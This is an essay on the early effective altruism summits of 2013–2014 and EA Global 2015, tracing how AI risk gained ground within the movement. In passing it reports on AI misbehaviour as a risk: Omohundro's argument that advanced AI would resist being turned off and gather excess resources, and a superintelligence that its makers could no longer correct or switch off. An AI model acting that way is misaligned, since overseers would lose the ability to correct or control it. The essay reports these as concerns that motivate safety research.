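# The Effective Altruism Summits of 2013–2014 and EA Global 2015, and the Rise of AI Risk

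## Who were the communities that met, and where did they stand by 2013?

Effective altruism (EA) is the project of using evidence and reasoning to find out what helps others most, and then doing it. It is also the name of the movement that grew up around that project. The movement held its first summit, a week-long gathering in the San Francisco Bay Area, in the summer of 2013. A second followed in 2014, and a larger conference series, EA Global, replaced the summits in 2015. The people who came had started with different concerns. Some wanted to end extreme poverty, and some wanted to reduce animal suffering. Others taught people to reason better, or feared that advanced AI might one day destroy humanity.

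### The shared idea

GiveWell, an organisation that researches charities and recommends a few of them to donors, defined effective altruism in its 2013 blog post *Effective altruism* as trying to do "as much good as possible with each dollar and each hour". This is demanding because it means asking whether money given to a respectable charity would do ten times as much good elsewhere. Effective altruists therefore try not to commit in advance to a cause area, meaning a broad problem on which altruists can spend their effort. Outsiders often disliked this approach. When GiveWell was looking for causes to take up, the advice it heard most was to "choose what you're passionate about".

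Much of the moral force behind effective altruism came from the philosopher Peter Singer. In an essay written in 1971 and published in 1972, he argued that people ought to relieve extreme suffering when they can do so with little sacrifice. Nearly everyone agrees that a passer-by should wade into a shallow pond to save a drowning child, even if it ruins a good suit. Singer held that distance makes no moral difference, so the same passer-by should give up luxuries to save children who are dying of poverty far away. According to EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*, arguments of this kind led the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord to calculate how much good he could do by donating over his lifetime. He estimated that one charity could cure a person of blindness for about £24. If he earned a professor's salary, lived on a student's budget and gave away the rest, he could pay for about 42,000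 cures.

Some effective altruists applied the same reasoning to animals. Muehlhauser's *Four focus areas of effective altruism* (2013) argues that animals vastly outnumber people and that a growing number of scientists think many of them feel pleasure and pain. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, published this blog post in the week after the first summit, and it became a standard map of the movement. It sorts effective altruists' work into poverty reduction, "meta" work such as spreading the idea and helping people choose careers, the far future, and animal suffering.

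He ordered the four areas roughly by how large and visible they seemed to him. The far future, which included AI, came third. The ranking was his impression and had no numbers behind it, but as the head of an AI organisation he had little reason to rank his own field too low. He could name only one organisation under animal suffering. A reader later complained on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, that the post had made these four areas look like the only ones.

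### Why some of them put AI first

The rationalist community had a separate origin. In November 2006 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky became the main contributors to a group blog, Overcoming Bias. In March 2009 Yudkowsky used his posts there to start LessWrong, whose motto, according to the EA Forum, is "community blog devoted to refining the art of human rationality". Its members studied and practised clearer thinking, meaning both holding accurate beliefs and reaching one's goals. Yudkowsky had co-founded MIRI, under another name, in 2000, and many of his readers came to share his concern about AI.

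AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause a catastrophe, mainly because their goals do not match human interests. People worried most about a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans in nearly all fields. If its makers specified its goal badly, they might no longer be able to correct it or switch it off. MIRI wanted to do the necessary research beforehand, so that humanity could one day build what Yudkowsky's circle called Friendly AI. Muehlhauser thought the potential benefit was as great as the danger, since Friendly AI could make enormous numbers of future people better off.

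An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently destroying humanity's long-term potential. (Global catastrophic risk is a looser term that includes very large worldwide damage from which humanity might recover.) The argument for putting such risks ahead of malaria rests on the number of people who could live in the future. If future people matter as much as people alive now, and humanity could last for a very long time or settle other planets, then nearly all the people whose lives could go well have yet to be born, and extinction would prevent all of those lives. For example, if ten trillion people might still live (an invented number), cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would save ten million lives on average, more than any charity could save by handing out bed nets. *Astronomical Waste*, a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had set out the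 underlying idea, and Nick Beckstead's doctoral thesis, submitted in May 2013, was about the importance of the far future.

Other effective altruists disputed several of these steps. The sum depends heavily on whether creating a new person is as good as saving an existing one. If it is not, most of the ten trillion no longer count. GiveWell mentioned this question in its August 2013 post as an example of a problem that some groups thought fundamental. GiveWell itself thought that such questions might be important but that further study seldom settles them, and it preferred to work where it could make progress.

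Muehlhauser reported that GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky and the blogger Paul Christiano argued that even if nearly all value lies in the far future, fighting poverty or building up the movement might secure more of it than direct efforts would. Another objection was the lack of evidence. Rice's *Timeline of effective altruism* lists LessWrong posts from July and August 2013 in which Peter Hurford explained why he was sceptical of unproven causes and asked how MIRI could know that it had a medium probability of success. Nobody could run a trial on preventing extinction, whereas GiveWell could cite data on the Against Malaria Foundation.

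The divisions between these communities were not fixed, though. A reader commenting on the August post objected that GiveWell's method favoured what charities could measure over larger needs such as malnutrition. Karnofsky agreed that GiveWell had so far been very focused on measurable, short-term results, and said that a newer programme, GiveWell Labs, was meant to change this.

### Oxford and the Bay Area

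*Meetup : San Francisco* (2013), a LessWrong notice for a salon three days before the first summit opened, described effective altruism as a movement "spread between two very specific places". It listed GiveWell, MIRI, the Center for Applied Rationality and Leverage Research in the Bay Area, and 80,000 Hours, The Life You Can Save and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Holly Morgan, who ran The Life You Can Save and was in town for a short visit, was to speak for about forty minutes about the English groups, which the Californians apparently did not know well.

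Most of the Oxford organisations had grown out of one another. William MacAskill, also a philosopher, recalled in *Getting inspired by cost effective giving* (2013) that he met Ord in May 2009. MacAskill had noticed that almost all his colleagues accepted Singer's argument but none lived by it. That November, he, Ord and Bernadette Young launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge 10% of their income to effective charities. Sixty-four people joined in the first year, pledging a total of $21 million.

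In February 2011 MacAskill and Ben Todd quietly started 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good through their careers. 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can both wanted to hire staff, which required a legal body, so they set up the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) as an umbrella organisation. According to CEA's *Our history*, each took on a new project in 2012. Giving What We Can incubated The Life You Can Save, which is named after a book by Singer and asks the public to pledge a share of their income to charities for the world's poorest. 80,000 Hours took in Effective Animal Activism, later renamed Animal Charity Evaluators. By that group's account, Eitan Fischer founded it because no other animal organisation was giving donors evidence-based advice focused on total impact. The Future of Humanity Institute was separate from these groups. Bostrom had founded it at Oxford University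 in 2005, and by 2013 it was the movement's main centre of research on existential risk.

The Bay Area groups had fewer origins in common. MIRI, originally the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had moved there in 2005, according to the Alignment Forum's *The SF Bay Area*. At the end of 2012 it sold its conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University, a separate organization, and agreed to change its own name to avoid confusion. MIRI (2013) said its mission was still "to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society", but that it would now do only research.

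Its work on rationality had gone to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley nonprofit that teaches reasoning and self-management in workshops. Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch founded CFAR in 2012. It did not officially favour any cause. In a December 2013 fundraising appeal, it said it wanted to create people "who can and will solve important problems", whatever those problems turned out to be. It had five full-time staff, each paid $3,500 a month.

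GiveWell was the newcomer to the region. While working in finance, Karnofsky, Elie Hassenfeld and some colleagues had looked for good places to give and found that the data often did not exist. In 2007 Karnofsky and Hassenfeld set up GiveWell to do the research full time. By February 2013 they had moved its office from New York to San Francisco to be near Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and because they hoped to reach more major donors there. Good Ventures had already given $2 million to GiveWell's top charities in 2012, according to GiveWell's review of the year (GiveWell 2013). Leverage Research, the organisation under Geoff Anders that ran the first two summits, worked on enlarging the movement and on psychological techniques to make its members more effective.

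Both causes had organizations on each side of the Atlantic. In the United States, GiveWell worked on poverty and MIRI on existential risk. In Britain, Giving What We Can worked on poverty and the Future of Humanity Institute on existential risk. An Oxford student who had pledged a tenth of her income and a Berkeley programmer who worried about AI therefore differed in both location and cause.

### What contact there was, and what a meeting could add

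The two sides already had ties. Ord, MacAskill and Morgan had been active on Felicifia, an online forum for utilitarians, who hold that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing. Carl Shulman and Brian Tomasik, who wrote on existential risk and animal suffering, had been active there too. Giving What We Can and The Life You Can Save recommended charities that GiveWell had picked out. MIRI ran LessWrong, where, by Muehlhauser's account, much of the movement's discussion took place.

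They had even argued together over what to call themselves. MacAskill, in *The history of the term ‘effective altruism’* (2014), went back through his old emails to reconstruct how it happened. In 2011 the usual label for a person who tried to do the most good was the joking "super-hardcore do-gooder", and the new umbrella body in Oxford needed something better. People from Leverage preferred "Strategic Altruism", Michelle Hutchinson liked "Rational Altruism", and MacAskill pushed for "Effective Altruism". In a vote that December, "Centre for Effective Altruism" won clearly. MacAskill had meant it as the name of a legal entity that the public would never see. He thought the phrase too abstract to catch on, Anders and a colleague, Mark Lee, disagreed with him, and he later admitted that they had been right. (Readers then pointed out that Yudkowsky had used "effective altruist" in 2007, and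 that the phrase had turned up on a wiki in 2003.)

The people who met at the end of June 2013 had shared a public name for only a few months. In March 2012, Jeff Kaufman was still weighing "Smart Giving" against "Effective Giving" in *A Name for a Movement?* (2012). He added a note in February 2013 that the community seemed to have standardised on "Effective Altruism", and Singer's TED talk under that title went online in May.

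Nearly all of this had happened through blogs, emails and occasional visits, which work well enough for trading arguments but much less well for deciding whether to start a project with someone or for getting over a dislike. The organisers of the 2014 events had these purposes in mind. Landau-Taylor, in *Effective Altruism Summit 2014* (2014), promised an intimate setting in which people could form lasting connections, and *Effective Altruism Summit is One Month Away* (2014) offered the prospect of friendships and collaborations. Morgan, who blogged from the first summit in *Effective Altruism Summit*, went home more optimistic about the groups working together. She also wanted to put more effort into preventing personal conflicts, which suggests that the goodwill needed to be maintained.

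A meeting might also lead people to change causes. Effective altruists said they were open to doing so, and many still had money or a career to commit. A donor interested in malaria could skip posts about AI online, but avoiding the subject would be harder during a week of shared meals. People focused on AI would also have to hear about malaria.

The dates below for the 2013 and 2014 meetings come from Rice's timeline, and those for 2015 from the organisers' announcement, *Save the date for EA Global in August*.

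| Event | Date | Place | Organiser | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA Summit 2013 | 30 June–6 July 2013 | San Francisco Bay Area | Leverage Research | Week-long residential gathering |
| EA Retreat 2014 | 27 July–1 August 2014 | San Francisco Bay Area | Leverage Research | Small residential event |
| EA Summit 2014 | 2–3 August 2014 | Berkeley, California (as announced) | Leverage Research | Weekend conference |
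| EA Global 2015, Google conference | 31 July–2 August 2015 | Google's Quad Campus, Mountain View, California | CEA | Three-day conference |
| EA Global 2015, Melbourne | 14–16 August 2015 | Melbourne | CEA | Three-day conference |
| EA Global 2015, Oxford | 28–30 August 2015 | Saïd Business School, Oxford University | CEA | Three-day conference |

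## What happened at the week-long summit of 2013?

Leverage Research hosted the first EA Summit in Oakland, California, from Sunday 30 June to Saturday 6 July 2013. Holly Morgan's almost daily posts on the blog of The Life You Can Save are the main record of the programme. They are short and cheerful, and she wrote some of them on very little sleep. She was writing for people who wanted to give to the world's poorest, which may have affected what she left out.

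### The house and the opening day

Morgan wrote that she was living with "75 other effective altruists" and was glad to have a second house down the road to sleep in. She said she would have paid good money to be there even if the hosts had shut everyone in for a week with no programme.

Other counts are lower. MIRI's *Greetings from the Executive Director* (2013), a newsletter from that summer, gives "60+ effective altruists", while HuffPost's *Elon Musk, Superintelligence, and Maximizing Social Good*, an article about the 2015 conference, gives 60 participants. MIRI's "60+" is compatible with 76, and the HuffPost contributor, writing two years later, may just have dropped the plus sign. Morgan may also have counted hosts and helpers whom the others left out. Hers is the only figure from someone writing in the house that week, so about 75 is the best estimate.

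Sunday began with icebreakers, and then eight organisations introduced themselves. Giving What We Can and The Life You Can Save asked people to pledge money to fight poverty. Effective Animal Activism worked on animal suffering, and MIRI on the dangers of AI. The other four were 80,000 Hours, CFAR, Leverage Research and The High Impact Network (THINK), a network of student groups that Leverage organised. These four tried to increase the number of altruists or make them more capable, whatever cause they chose.

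One in eight of the listed organisations worked on AI, but the list is a poor guide to the size of each cause. GiveWell and the Future of Humanity Institute were not on it, though GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky spoke two days later. Morgan added that many more organisations had people at the summit.

In the evening Peter Singer gave a talk by Skype about building a movement, and Morgan took three lessons from it. One was that his drowning child argument needs only one charity that has proved effective, so it can survive the common objection that aid in general doesn't work. Morgan thought GiveWell had shown enough about the Against Malaria Foundation to meet that requirement. Another was to remember that newcomers don't think like effective altruists, which Morgan did by reminding herself how strange she had once found many of the ideas. Singer also told them to avoid infighting,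 which was sensible advice because people who gave to malaria charities were sharing the house with people who thought the money should go to AI research.

### Thiel on technology

The investor Peter Thiel, who had funded some of the groups present, spoke on Monday evening. According to Morgan, Thiel's theory was that the world needs technological progress more than it needs globalisation. He used "globalisation" to mean copying useful technologies that already exist, or going "from 1 to many", and "technological progress" to mean inventing new ones, or going "from 0 to 1". He thought inventing new technologies would produce more value.

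This was awkward for the people in Thiel's audience who gave to GiveWell's top charities. Bed nets are an existing technology, and handing out millions more of them is a clear case of going from one to many. If Thiel was right, these donors were paying for the less valuable kind of progress.

Morgan asked Thiel why technological progress is a good thing at all. She thought it probably was, but she could see how it might not be, since technology had also made factory farming possible and so caused an unprecedented number of animals to suffer. Thiel answered that moving resources from globalisation to technology would be good for everyone, including the developing world. By Morgan's account, he did not address the animals. Her question also applied to AI, although she didn't mention it. By 2013 MIRI's work rested on the fear that AI might turn out very badly.

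### Tuesday's talks on evidence and causes

The organisers had divided the week roughly into "effective altruism days" and "rationality days", and Tuesday was an effective altruism day. Morgan slept through the first sessions, which introduced the ideas that set effective altruism apart, so she gave her readers three terms to look up. "Replaceability" means that if another good doctor would have taken your job anyway, you add only the difference between your work and theirs. A "multiplier" turns one dollar into several, for example by paying for fundraising. An "expected value calculation" weights how good each outcome would be by how likely it is, as in the argument for prioritising extinction risk over malaria.

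Andrew Critch, a co-founder of CFAR, led the first session she attended, on how to assess evidence. He offered three topics and asked people to raise a hand for each one they wanted. About 12 hands went up for Bayesian updating, 7 for scientific evidence and 6 for arguments, so he spent 30 minutes on the first and 15 on each of the others.

Bayesian updating means changing your confidence in a claim according to how much more likely the new evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For example, suppose you give a charity's programme a 10% chance of working, or odds of 1 to 9. A trial then produces a result that is four times as likely if the programme works as if it doesn't. Your odds should then rise to 4 to 9, or about 31%. The method matters for the dispute between causes because it doesn't require a trial. Someone can also update on an argument about AI, although it is far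 harder to estimate how much more likely the argument would be if the danger were real.

Rob Wiblin, of the Centre for Effective Altruism, spoke on "global prioritization", research into which causes most deserve people's effort. He asked the audience why it might be a mistake for 20% of effective altruists to work on this, then asked for a show of hands on which of their answers were key risks. Morgan didn't record the answers, but she did record a remark of his that she liked, that it can make sense to look for your keys under the lamppost first even though they are probably not there.

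The line alludes to an old joke about a drunk who searches for his keys under a streetlamp because that is where he can see. In charity, the light stands for good evidence. Wiblin seems to have meant that the best cause is probably not one of the easily measured ones, but that measurable causes can still be the right place to start. GiveWell had started with measurable causes, while the people at MIRI had gone straight to one that was hard to measure.

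Morgan described how Karnofsky took questions after his talk on GiveWell (he numbered the raised hands and answered them in order) but not what he said. In the comments on *Effective Altruism Summit 2014*, which announced the next year's event, one person recommended the video of Karnofsky's keynote to anyone new to effective altruism. Another had followed GiveWell closely since late 2009 and still "learned a bunch of new stuff" from it. A third, who had attended in 2013, recommended going to the summit more highly than giving the price of the ticket to a favourite charity.

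### Three days of rationality training

CFAR taught eleven sessions, selected from its usual workshops, on Monday, Wednesday and Thursday. Morgan wrote that everyone attended them. No single cause took up nearly as much of the timetable.

Geoff Anders, who ran Leverage and had taken a CFAR workshop in July 2012, explained why he had invited them. In a statement that CFAR published, he called its training the best in the world and said that "rationality is an essential part of effective altruism". He thought many of CFAR's tools could each make a person at least 10% more effective, so if everyone went home with just one, the expected impact of the whole movement would rise significantly. On his figures, one tool each for 75 people would be worth about seven or eight extra people. The 10% looks like a guess, though, and CFAR had an obvious reason to publicise it.

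Morgan described three of the sessions. The first was comfort zone expansion, or CoZE, which CFAR ran in the city centre on Wednesday. Participants did awkward things on purpose to become less afraid of ordinary social awkwardness. They chose activities suited to them, warmed up with improv games, heard stories of earlier outings and then went separately into a shopping mall. One man taught a stranger to play chess. Someone talked ten people into forming a massage train. Another man offered, for a fee, to put the first scratch on people's new phones so that they could stop worrying about it. Morgan spoke to about ten strangers but did not get as far as asking any of them to pledge money to charity, and by the end salespeople had got $80 from her, which she called "reverse CoZE".

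"Delegating to yourself" was about procrastination. The idea is to treat your future selves as colleagues. You should leave a job to a colleague only if they are better placed to do it, so you should put something off only if you will later know more, be less tired, or be nearer the shop. CFAR compared procrastination to the bystander effect, in which people in a group are less likely to help than a person alone because each waits for someone else to act. Similarly, someone who says "I'll do it tomorrow" every day keeps leaving the job to a future self, and it never gets done.

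The third session, "offline habit training", taught people to rehearse a habit before they needed it by repeatedly pairing a trigger with an action for about ten minutes. Morgan's example was talking to street fundraisers about effective charities. You walk up and down a street where several fundraisers are working. Each time you see one, you imagine that their clipboard is a wad of donations about to burn, and that talking to them will save it. Afterwards, seeing a clipboard is supposed to prompt you to start talking.

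Morgan was delighted with all of it ("CFAR is good. Like, really good"), so at least one person from the poverty side of the movement liked the sessions. But she wrote this during the week, too early to know whether the habits would last.

Some attendees wanted to link rationality and altruism even more closely. One, who gave a talk on building communities, wrote afterwards that it is better to start a self-improvement club that is also about effective altruism than the reverse, because such a club attracts people who don't already see themselves as saving the world. Members of the speaker's own group began each meeting by reporting what they had achieved since the last one and ended it by setting new goals, so that they earned approval by doing things. The speaker thought people in a club purely about altruism could too easily earn approval by sounding altruistic.

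The evenings were less serious. People sang over drinks on Tuesday and built a mattress fort on another night. Morgan also says they climbed a hill to watch the 4 July fireworks on the evening of Day 4, but her Day 1 was a Sunday and her Day 3 a Tuesday, so Day 4 was Wednesday 3 July. *Timeline of effective altruism* gives dates that match this. She probably confused Day 4 with Day 5, unless the group watched a town's display held a day early.

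### How much of the week was about AI?

Morgan's posts alone would suggest that AI hardly came up. She lists MIRI among the organisations on Sunday and quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky on Friday, but she does not describe any talk on AI.

At least one talk at the summit was about AI. Self-Aware Systems' *Effective Altruism Summit Talk* (2013) records that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro spoke in Oakland on 2 July about "Positive Intelligent Technologies". Omohundro had argued since 2008 that advanced AI systems would share certain "drives" almost regardless of what their makers wanted. Staying switched on and having more resources help a system achieve nearly any goal, so without careful design it will tend to resist being turned off and to acquire more resources than it needs. In his abstract, Omohundro promised to cover these drives and "techniques for promoting the good and preventing the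 bad". He presented intelligent technology as something that could have a hugely positive effect as well as an unexpectedly negative one, which was probably a good way to introduce the subject to people who had come to hear about causes such as malaria.

Morgan heard Critch and Wiblin on Tuesday, 2 July. She said she would leave the content of that day to other bloggers and write about useful habits instead, so her not mentioning Omohundro is little evidence of how his talk was received. She also slept through every session on the last day. MIRI reported that it had "presented" at the summit, which may refer to the Sunday introduction or a separate talk.

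The Friday post for The Life You Can Save listed six highlights. One was a remark by Yudkowsky, who was comparing gifts to a local pet shelter with more ambitious projects and said that "converting the reachable universe into QALYs…is also cute." Others included advice to give regularly instead of in one annual lump, because you then get the warm glow more often, and an implausible claim that practice can make a person read about 500% faster.

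A QALY, or quality-adjusted life year, is a year of life in full health, and health economists use it to compare treatments. The reachable universe is the part of space that travellers from Earth could ever get to. Yudkowsky was imagining a future in which people or other minds have settled all of it and are living well. He was joking that people give to pet shelters because puppies are cute but feel nothing about this far larger good. He wanted his listeners to feel about it as they felt about the puppies. Morgan, whose organisation raised money for the global poor, wrote that she would work on forming that mental association.

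That is a small piece of evidence that the meeting could move people between causes, or at least make them friendlier to each other's causes. The guests' backgrounds matter more. Morgan met "a lot of people" at the summit who had first become interested in effective altruism through LessWrong, and anyone who had spent long on that site had probably read Yudkowsky on AI already. AI risk therefore had a following among the guests, regardless of how much time the schedule gave it.

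### Muehlhauser's map

On 8 July, two days after the summit ended, Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI published *Four focus areas of effective altruism*. He wrote that it had been a pleasure to see all the major strands of the movement in one place, and described what they had in common and where they differed.

He thought effective altruists tended to share five traits. They care equally about people everywhere. They judge causes by their consequences, which can include justice and fairness as well as happiness and health. They want to do as much good as possible. They think scientifically and in numbers. They are willing to make substantial changes to their own lives, by switching charities or careers or by spending a lot of time comparing causes. He was careful not to say that they all trusted explicit cost-effectiveness calculations.

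The first trait covers people in other places but does not mention animals or people in other centuries, the points on which the guests in Oakland disagreed. An effective altruist could have all five traits and still think two of Muehlhauser's four areas (in his order, poverty, "meta" work, the far future and animal suffering) were a mistake.

MIRI fell under the third area. Muehlhauser listed it after the Future of Humanity Institute and noted that a third body, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, might join them if it found funding. But many people in the second area also had ties to MIRI. That area included 80,000 Hours, Leverage and CFAR, which had taken over MIRI's work on rationality. CFAR's official purpose was only to train people to reason, but Muehlhauser wrote that in practice it was "deeply embedded in the effective altruism community". Ranking the far future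 third therefore understated how much of the movement's infrastructure was run by people who took AI seriously.

Ten years later, when effective altruists were arguing about whether the movement had recently shifted towards the long-term future, a commenter on *When Did EA Start?* wrote that talk of a late pivot was mostly wrong, because all four strands had been major themes at this summit. Another commenter replied that nobody denied the strands had been present from the start, and that the complaint was that one of them had since come to dominate. Both can be right, but the 2013 programme is evidence only for the first claim.

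Muehlhauser left environmentalism out because he knew of few effective altruists who had looked closely at the other areas and still put it first. A reader asked why politics was missing too. The reader argued that approval voting, which lets people vote for as many candidates as they like, would remove several senseless biases from elections with only a tiny change to the rules. The reader suspected that rationalists avoided politics because progress is hard to measure and the arguments turn nasty.

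### Does valuing future people mean wanting more of them?

Muehlhauser had written that many effective altruists value future people roughly as much as living people, "and therefore" think that nearly all potential value lies in the astronomical numbers of people who might live in the far future. A reader objected to the "therefore", which started the longest argument under the post.

Suppose two people agree that a child living in 2513 would matter as much as a child living now. One thinks it would be a terrible loss if there were no children in 2513. The other thinks that any children alive then should have good lives, but that nobody is worse off if there are none. Only the first has a reason to count trillions of missing lives as the main harm of extinction. The reader took the second view, summed up as "Make people happy, not happy people", and found it tiresome that anyone who rejected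 the conclusion had to keep explaining that they did not care less about the future.

Nick Beckstead, whose thesis Muehlhauser had cited, replied that the two camps disagreed less than they seemed to. Nearly all possible suffering lies in the far future, he argued, because nearly all people would live then, so the long run matters most even to someone who cares only about preventing suffering. The reader called this obvious but said it left the practical question open. If it is no loss when happy people are never born, but miserable lives are very bad, then helping humanity survive and settle other planets might do more harm than good.

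Another commenter then brought up AI. They didn't see why a larger population had to include miserable people, since a superintelligence with the right goals and no rivals could guarantee everyone a minimum standard of living. The reader replied that no one could be sure such a system would arrive, or that it would be friendly if it did. The reader argued that the expected number of tortured lives mattered most, and that this number was enormous across all the ways the future might go.

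Others tried to quantify it. One pointed out that even Brian Tomasik, who was gloomy about the future, had estimated that its expected happiness would be 2 to 50 times its expected suffering, if pleasure and pain were weighed as ordinary people weigh them. Tomasik replied that he thought the ordinary weighting was "insane", because it meant accepting a minute of medieval torture in exchange for a few days or weeks of good life. By his own weighting, the future was almost certain to be negative on balance, though he still gave about a 30% chance that it would be better for life from Earth to colonise space, because it might prevent suffering elsewhere. An opponent answered that people's behaviour doesn't support Tomasik's view, since they don't put down a pet in pain from an injury that will heal, and they go on having children whose lives will contain some pain.

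Nobody settled the exchange rate, and it is hard to see what evidence could. But the first reader was right about the logic. The usual argument for putting extinction first requires not just valuing future people equally but also believing that creating good lives is itself important.

Muehlhauser deleted the "therefore". The reader said that the sentence still implied it and suggested saying outright that many effective altruists think it morally urgent to bring new people into existence. Muehlhauser declined. He wanted to keep the point about time because he was writing for newcomers, many of whom, especially those who had studied economics, thought that future people counted for less. He also didn't want to lengthen the passage, and thought a link to Beckstead's thesis was enough. He later changed "far future" to "long-term future". The copy of *Four focus areas of effective altruism*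 on the EA Forum kept both old wordings, including the "therefore".

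## What changed in 2014, and why did Leverage Research stop running the event?

In 2014, Leverage Research replaced the single week of 2013 with two events. A residential retreat ran from 27 July to 1 August, and a larger conference, which kept the name EA Summit, followed on 2–3 August. Ben Landau-Taylor announced both in *Effective Altruism Summit 2014*. He wanted a bigger summit to make room for the growing movement and its many new projects, and he intended the retreat to be like the 2013 week in Oakland.

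The retreat was originally scheduled to follow the weekend event. A version of the announcement on the EA Forum, under the heading *Why is there an application?* (2014), gives the retreat's dates as 4–9 August. The organisers don't seem to have explained the switch. One advantage of the new order was that the retreat guests would already know each other when the weekend attendees arrived.

The two versions also describe the movement differently. Landau-Taylor told LessWrong readers that rationality and existential risk reduction were "more than ever" part of effective altruism, "and so" he was glad to invite them. The EA Forum version omits that sentence. It welcomes people who are "new to the movement and want to meet the community", while the LessWrong version welcomes people who want to join others in using rationality to improve the world.

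Landau-Taylor's "more than ever" line is weak evidence that AI risk was gaining ground. He had an event to fill, and he used the line only on a website full of people who already cared about existential risk and would be pleased to read it. Applications had only just opened, so he could not have been describing the guest list. Still, as an organiser he was well placed to notice a change in the movement, and he may have been right.

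### Getting in, and who was expected

Everyone had to apply, which puzzled some readers. One pointed out that most conferences don't have applications. Others guessed that the organisers wanted to choose guests by interest rather than willingness to pay, or that they couldn't afford a larger venue. Landau-Taylor answered that space was limited and "we have to be pretty selective". Some applicants were still waiting for a decision after about six weeks.

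A month before the summit, the organisers seemed less selective. The retreat was full, but *Effective Altruism Summit is One Month Away* advertised places at the weekend conference, especially for newcomers who did not yet work full time on anything related to effective altruism. Tickets cost $600, with discounts for people who couldn't afford that, and those who paid in full helped cover the discounts. If all the expected guests had paid full price, ticket sales would have brought in $105,000. The organisers promised that none of the organisations involved would make a profit.

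One reader thought the $600 ticket sounded expensive compared with other uses of the money. At Toby Ord's old estimate of £24 to cure a person of blindness, it would have paid for about 14 cures. Another reader answered that business and nonprofit summits easily cost more than $2,000. That shows the price was normal for a conference, but effective altruists would still want to know whether attending did more good than the cures.

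The organisers expected 175 people at the 2014 summit and called it the movement's largest gathering so far. No final count or full timetable seems to have survived. If that forecast was right, the summit was more than twice the size of the 2013 one. The 2015 conference at Google had over 400 people, according to HuffPost, which would be more than double the 2014 figure.

The 2014 summit was probably held in Berkeley, the location given in the organisers' post. *Timeline of effective altruism* cites a summit web page with "San Francisco" in its title, but so did the title of the 2013 page, and that event took place in Oakland. The organisers were probably using the name of the best-known city nearby.

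The advertisement for the 2014 summit named nine organisations that would have people there. Four worked mainly on poverty: GiveWell, Giving What We Can, The Life You Can Save and GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households. Two worked on existential risk, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. The other three were CFAR, 80,000 Hours and Leverage itself. Of the eight organisations that introduced themselves on the first day in 2013, two had worked on poverty and one on AI, so the ratio between the two causes stayed the same. (No animal organisation was among the nine, though the summit's website did list Animal Charity Evaluators, under its old name.) The list doesn't show how much time each cause got, but it gives no sign that existential risk was taking attention away from poverty.

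### What MIRI told the effective altruists

MIRI's part in 2014 is much easier to trace than in 2013. According to MIRI (2014), its people gave four talks across the retreat and the summit, joined a panel and held office hours. Luke Muehlhauser introduced the organisation and gave a talk called "Steering the Future of AI". Eliezer Yudkowsky gave "Why We're Doing It and What MIRI is Doing" and "Caring about Many Distant People in Strange Situations".

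The last title suggests that he returned to the subject of his pet-shelter joke in Oakland. He used no slides for the 2014 talk, so little besides the title survives.

The best guide to MIRI's case at the time is *Why MIRI?*, a short profile for a forthcoming book on effective altruism. MIRI (2014) posted it in April and linked to it from its account of the talks. In the profile, MIRI starts with Nick Beckstead's case for the far future, framed in terms of the "general trajectory" of our descendants. It then presents smarter-than-human AI as the point where people today have the most influence over that trajectory. MIRI thought that no other future development had "more upside or downside".

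Even if all this is true, it doesn't follow that anyone should give money to MIRI, because there might be nothing useful to do. The profile therefore claims that the research is tractable, urgent and uncrowded.

To show that the work was tractable, MIRI listed open problems that its researchers and workshop guests were studying: how an AI could keep its original goals while learning and rewriting its own code, how its makers could give it desirable goals to begin with, and how they could make sure that advanced AIs would cooperate with each other. MIRI admitted that the work was still theoretical but said it was making "clear conceptual progress".

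The case for urgency depended on when smarter-than-human AI would arrive and how long the mathematics would take. MIRI's own estimates and surveys of AI scientists put its arrival in the second half of the century, if not sooner. Mathematical problems of this kind often take decades to solve because each result builds on earlier ones. If the AI were to arrive in 2060 and the mathematics took 40 years, for example, researchers would have to start by 2020, long before the danger was visible. MIRI added that AI might also arrive with little warning.

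MIRI thought Friendly AI was uncrowded, with perhaps fewer than five people in the world working on it full time. On that estimate, one more researcher would have enlarged the field by at least a fifth, a far larger proportion than one more donor would have added to malaria charities.

The argument suited its audience because it used effective altruists' own way of comparing causes. Framing it in terms of a "trajectory" also avoided part of the dispute under Muehlhauser's 2013 post, since someone who sees no loss when happy people are never born can still want future people to have better lives.

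The weakest part was tractability. Having very few researchers is an opportunity if the problem can be solved, but a field may also be small because nobody knows how to make progress in it. Donors had no good way to tell which was true of this field, since MIRI could offer only its own judgement that its concepts were getting clearer.

The profile's ending was the part most likely to annoy people who gave to the poor. MIRI accepted that better altruism, reasoning and global coordination would "play a role", but wrote that failing to solve the AI problem would "render humanity's other efforts moot". That is true only if nearly all the value of an action lies in its effects on the distant future, because a child who survives malaria gains decades of life whatever happens to humanity later.

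### Was Peter Thiel the keynote speaker?

Thiel spoke again in 2014. His appearance attracted little notice then, but it became a point of dispute years later, after he became known for supporting Donald Trump. In *Did Peter Thiel give "the keynote address at an EA conference"?*, DPiepgrass (2022) asked about the basis for this claim, which the critic Phil Torres (now Émile Torres) had made in an editorial against longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. A user called Linch thought it referred to the 2013 summit, and Ruby added that Thiel had also spoken in 2014. Evan Gaensbauer gave the most detailed answer, that Thiel was one of several keynote speakers in 2013 and the only one in 2014.

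Other records support the claim about 2013, when Holden Karnofsky also gave a keynote. For 2014, the timeline also lists Thiel as a speaker, citing the summit's website, and there is little reason to doubt that he was there. The claim that he was the only keynote speaker may well be right, but it rests on what Gaensbauer wrote eight years later, either from memory or from something he had read and didn't cite. DPiepgrass thought it unfair to use the connection to Thiel against the movement anyway, because Trump did not run for president until 2015.

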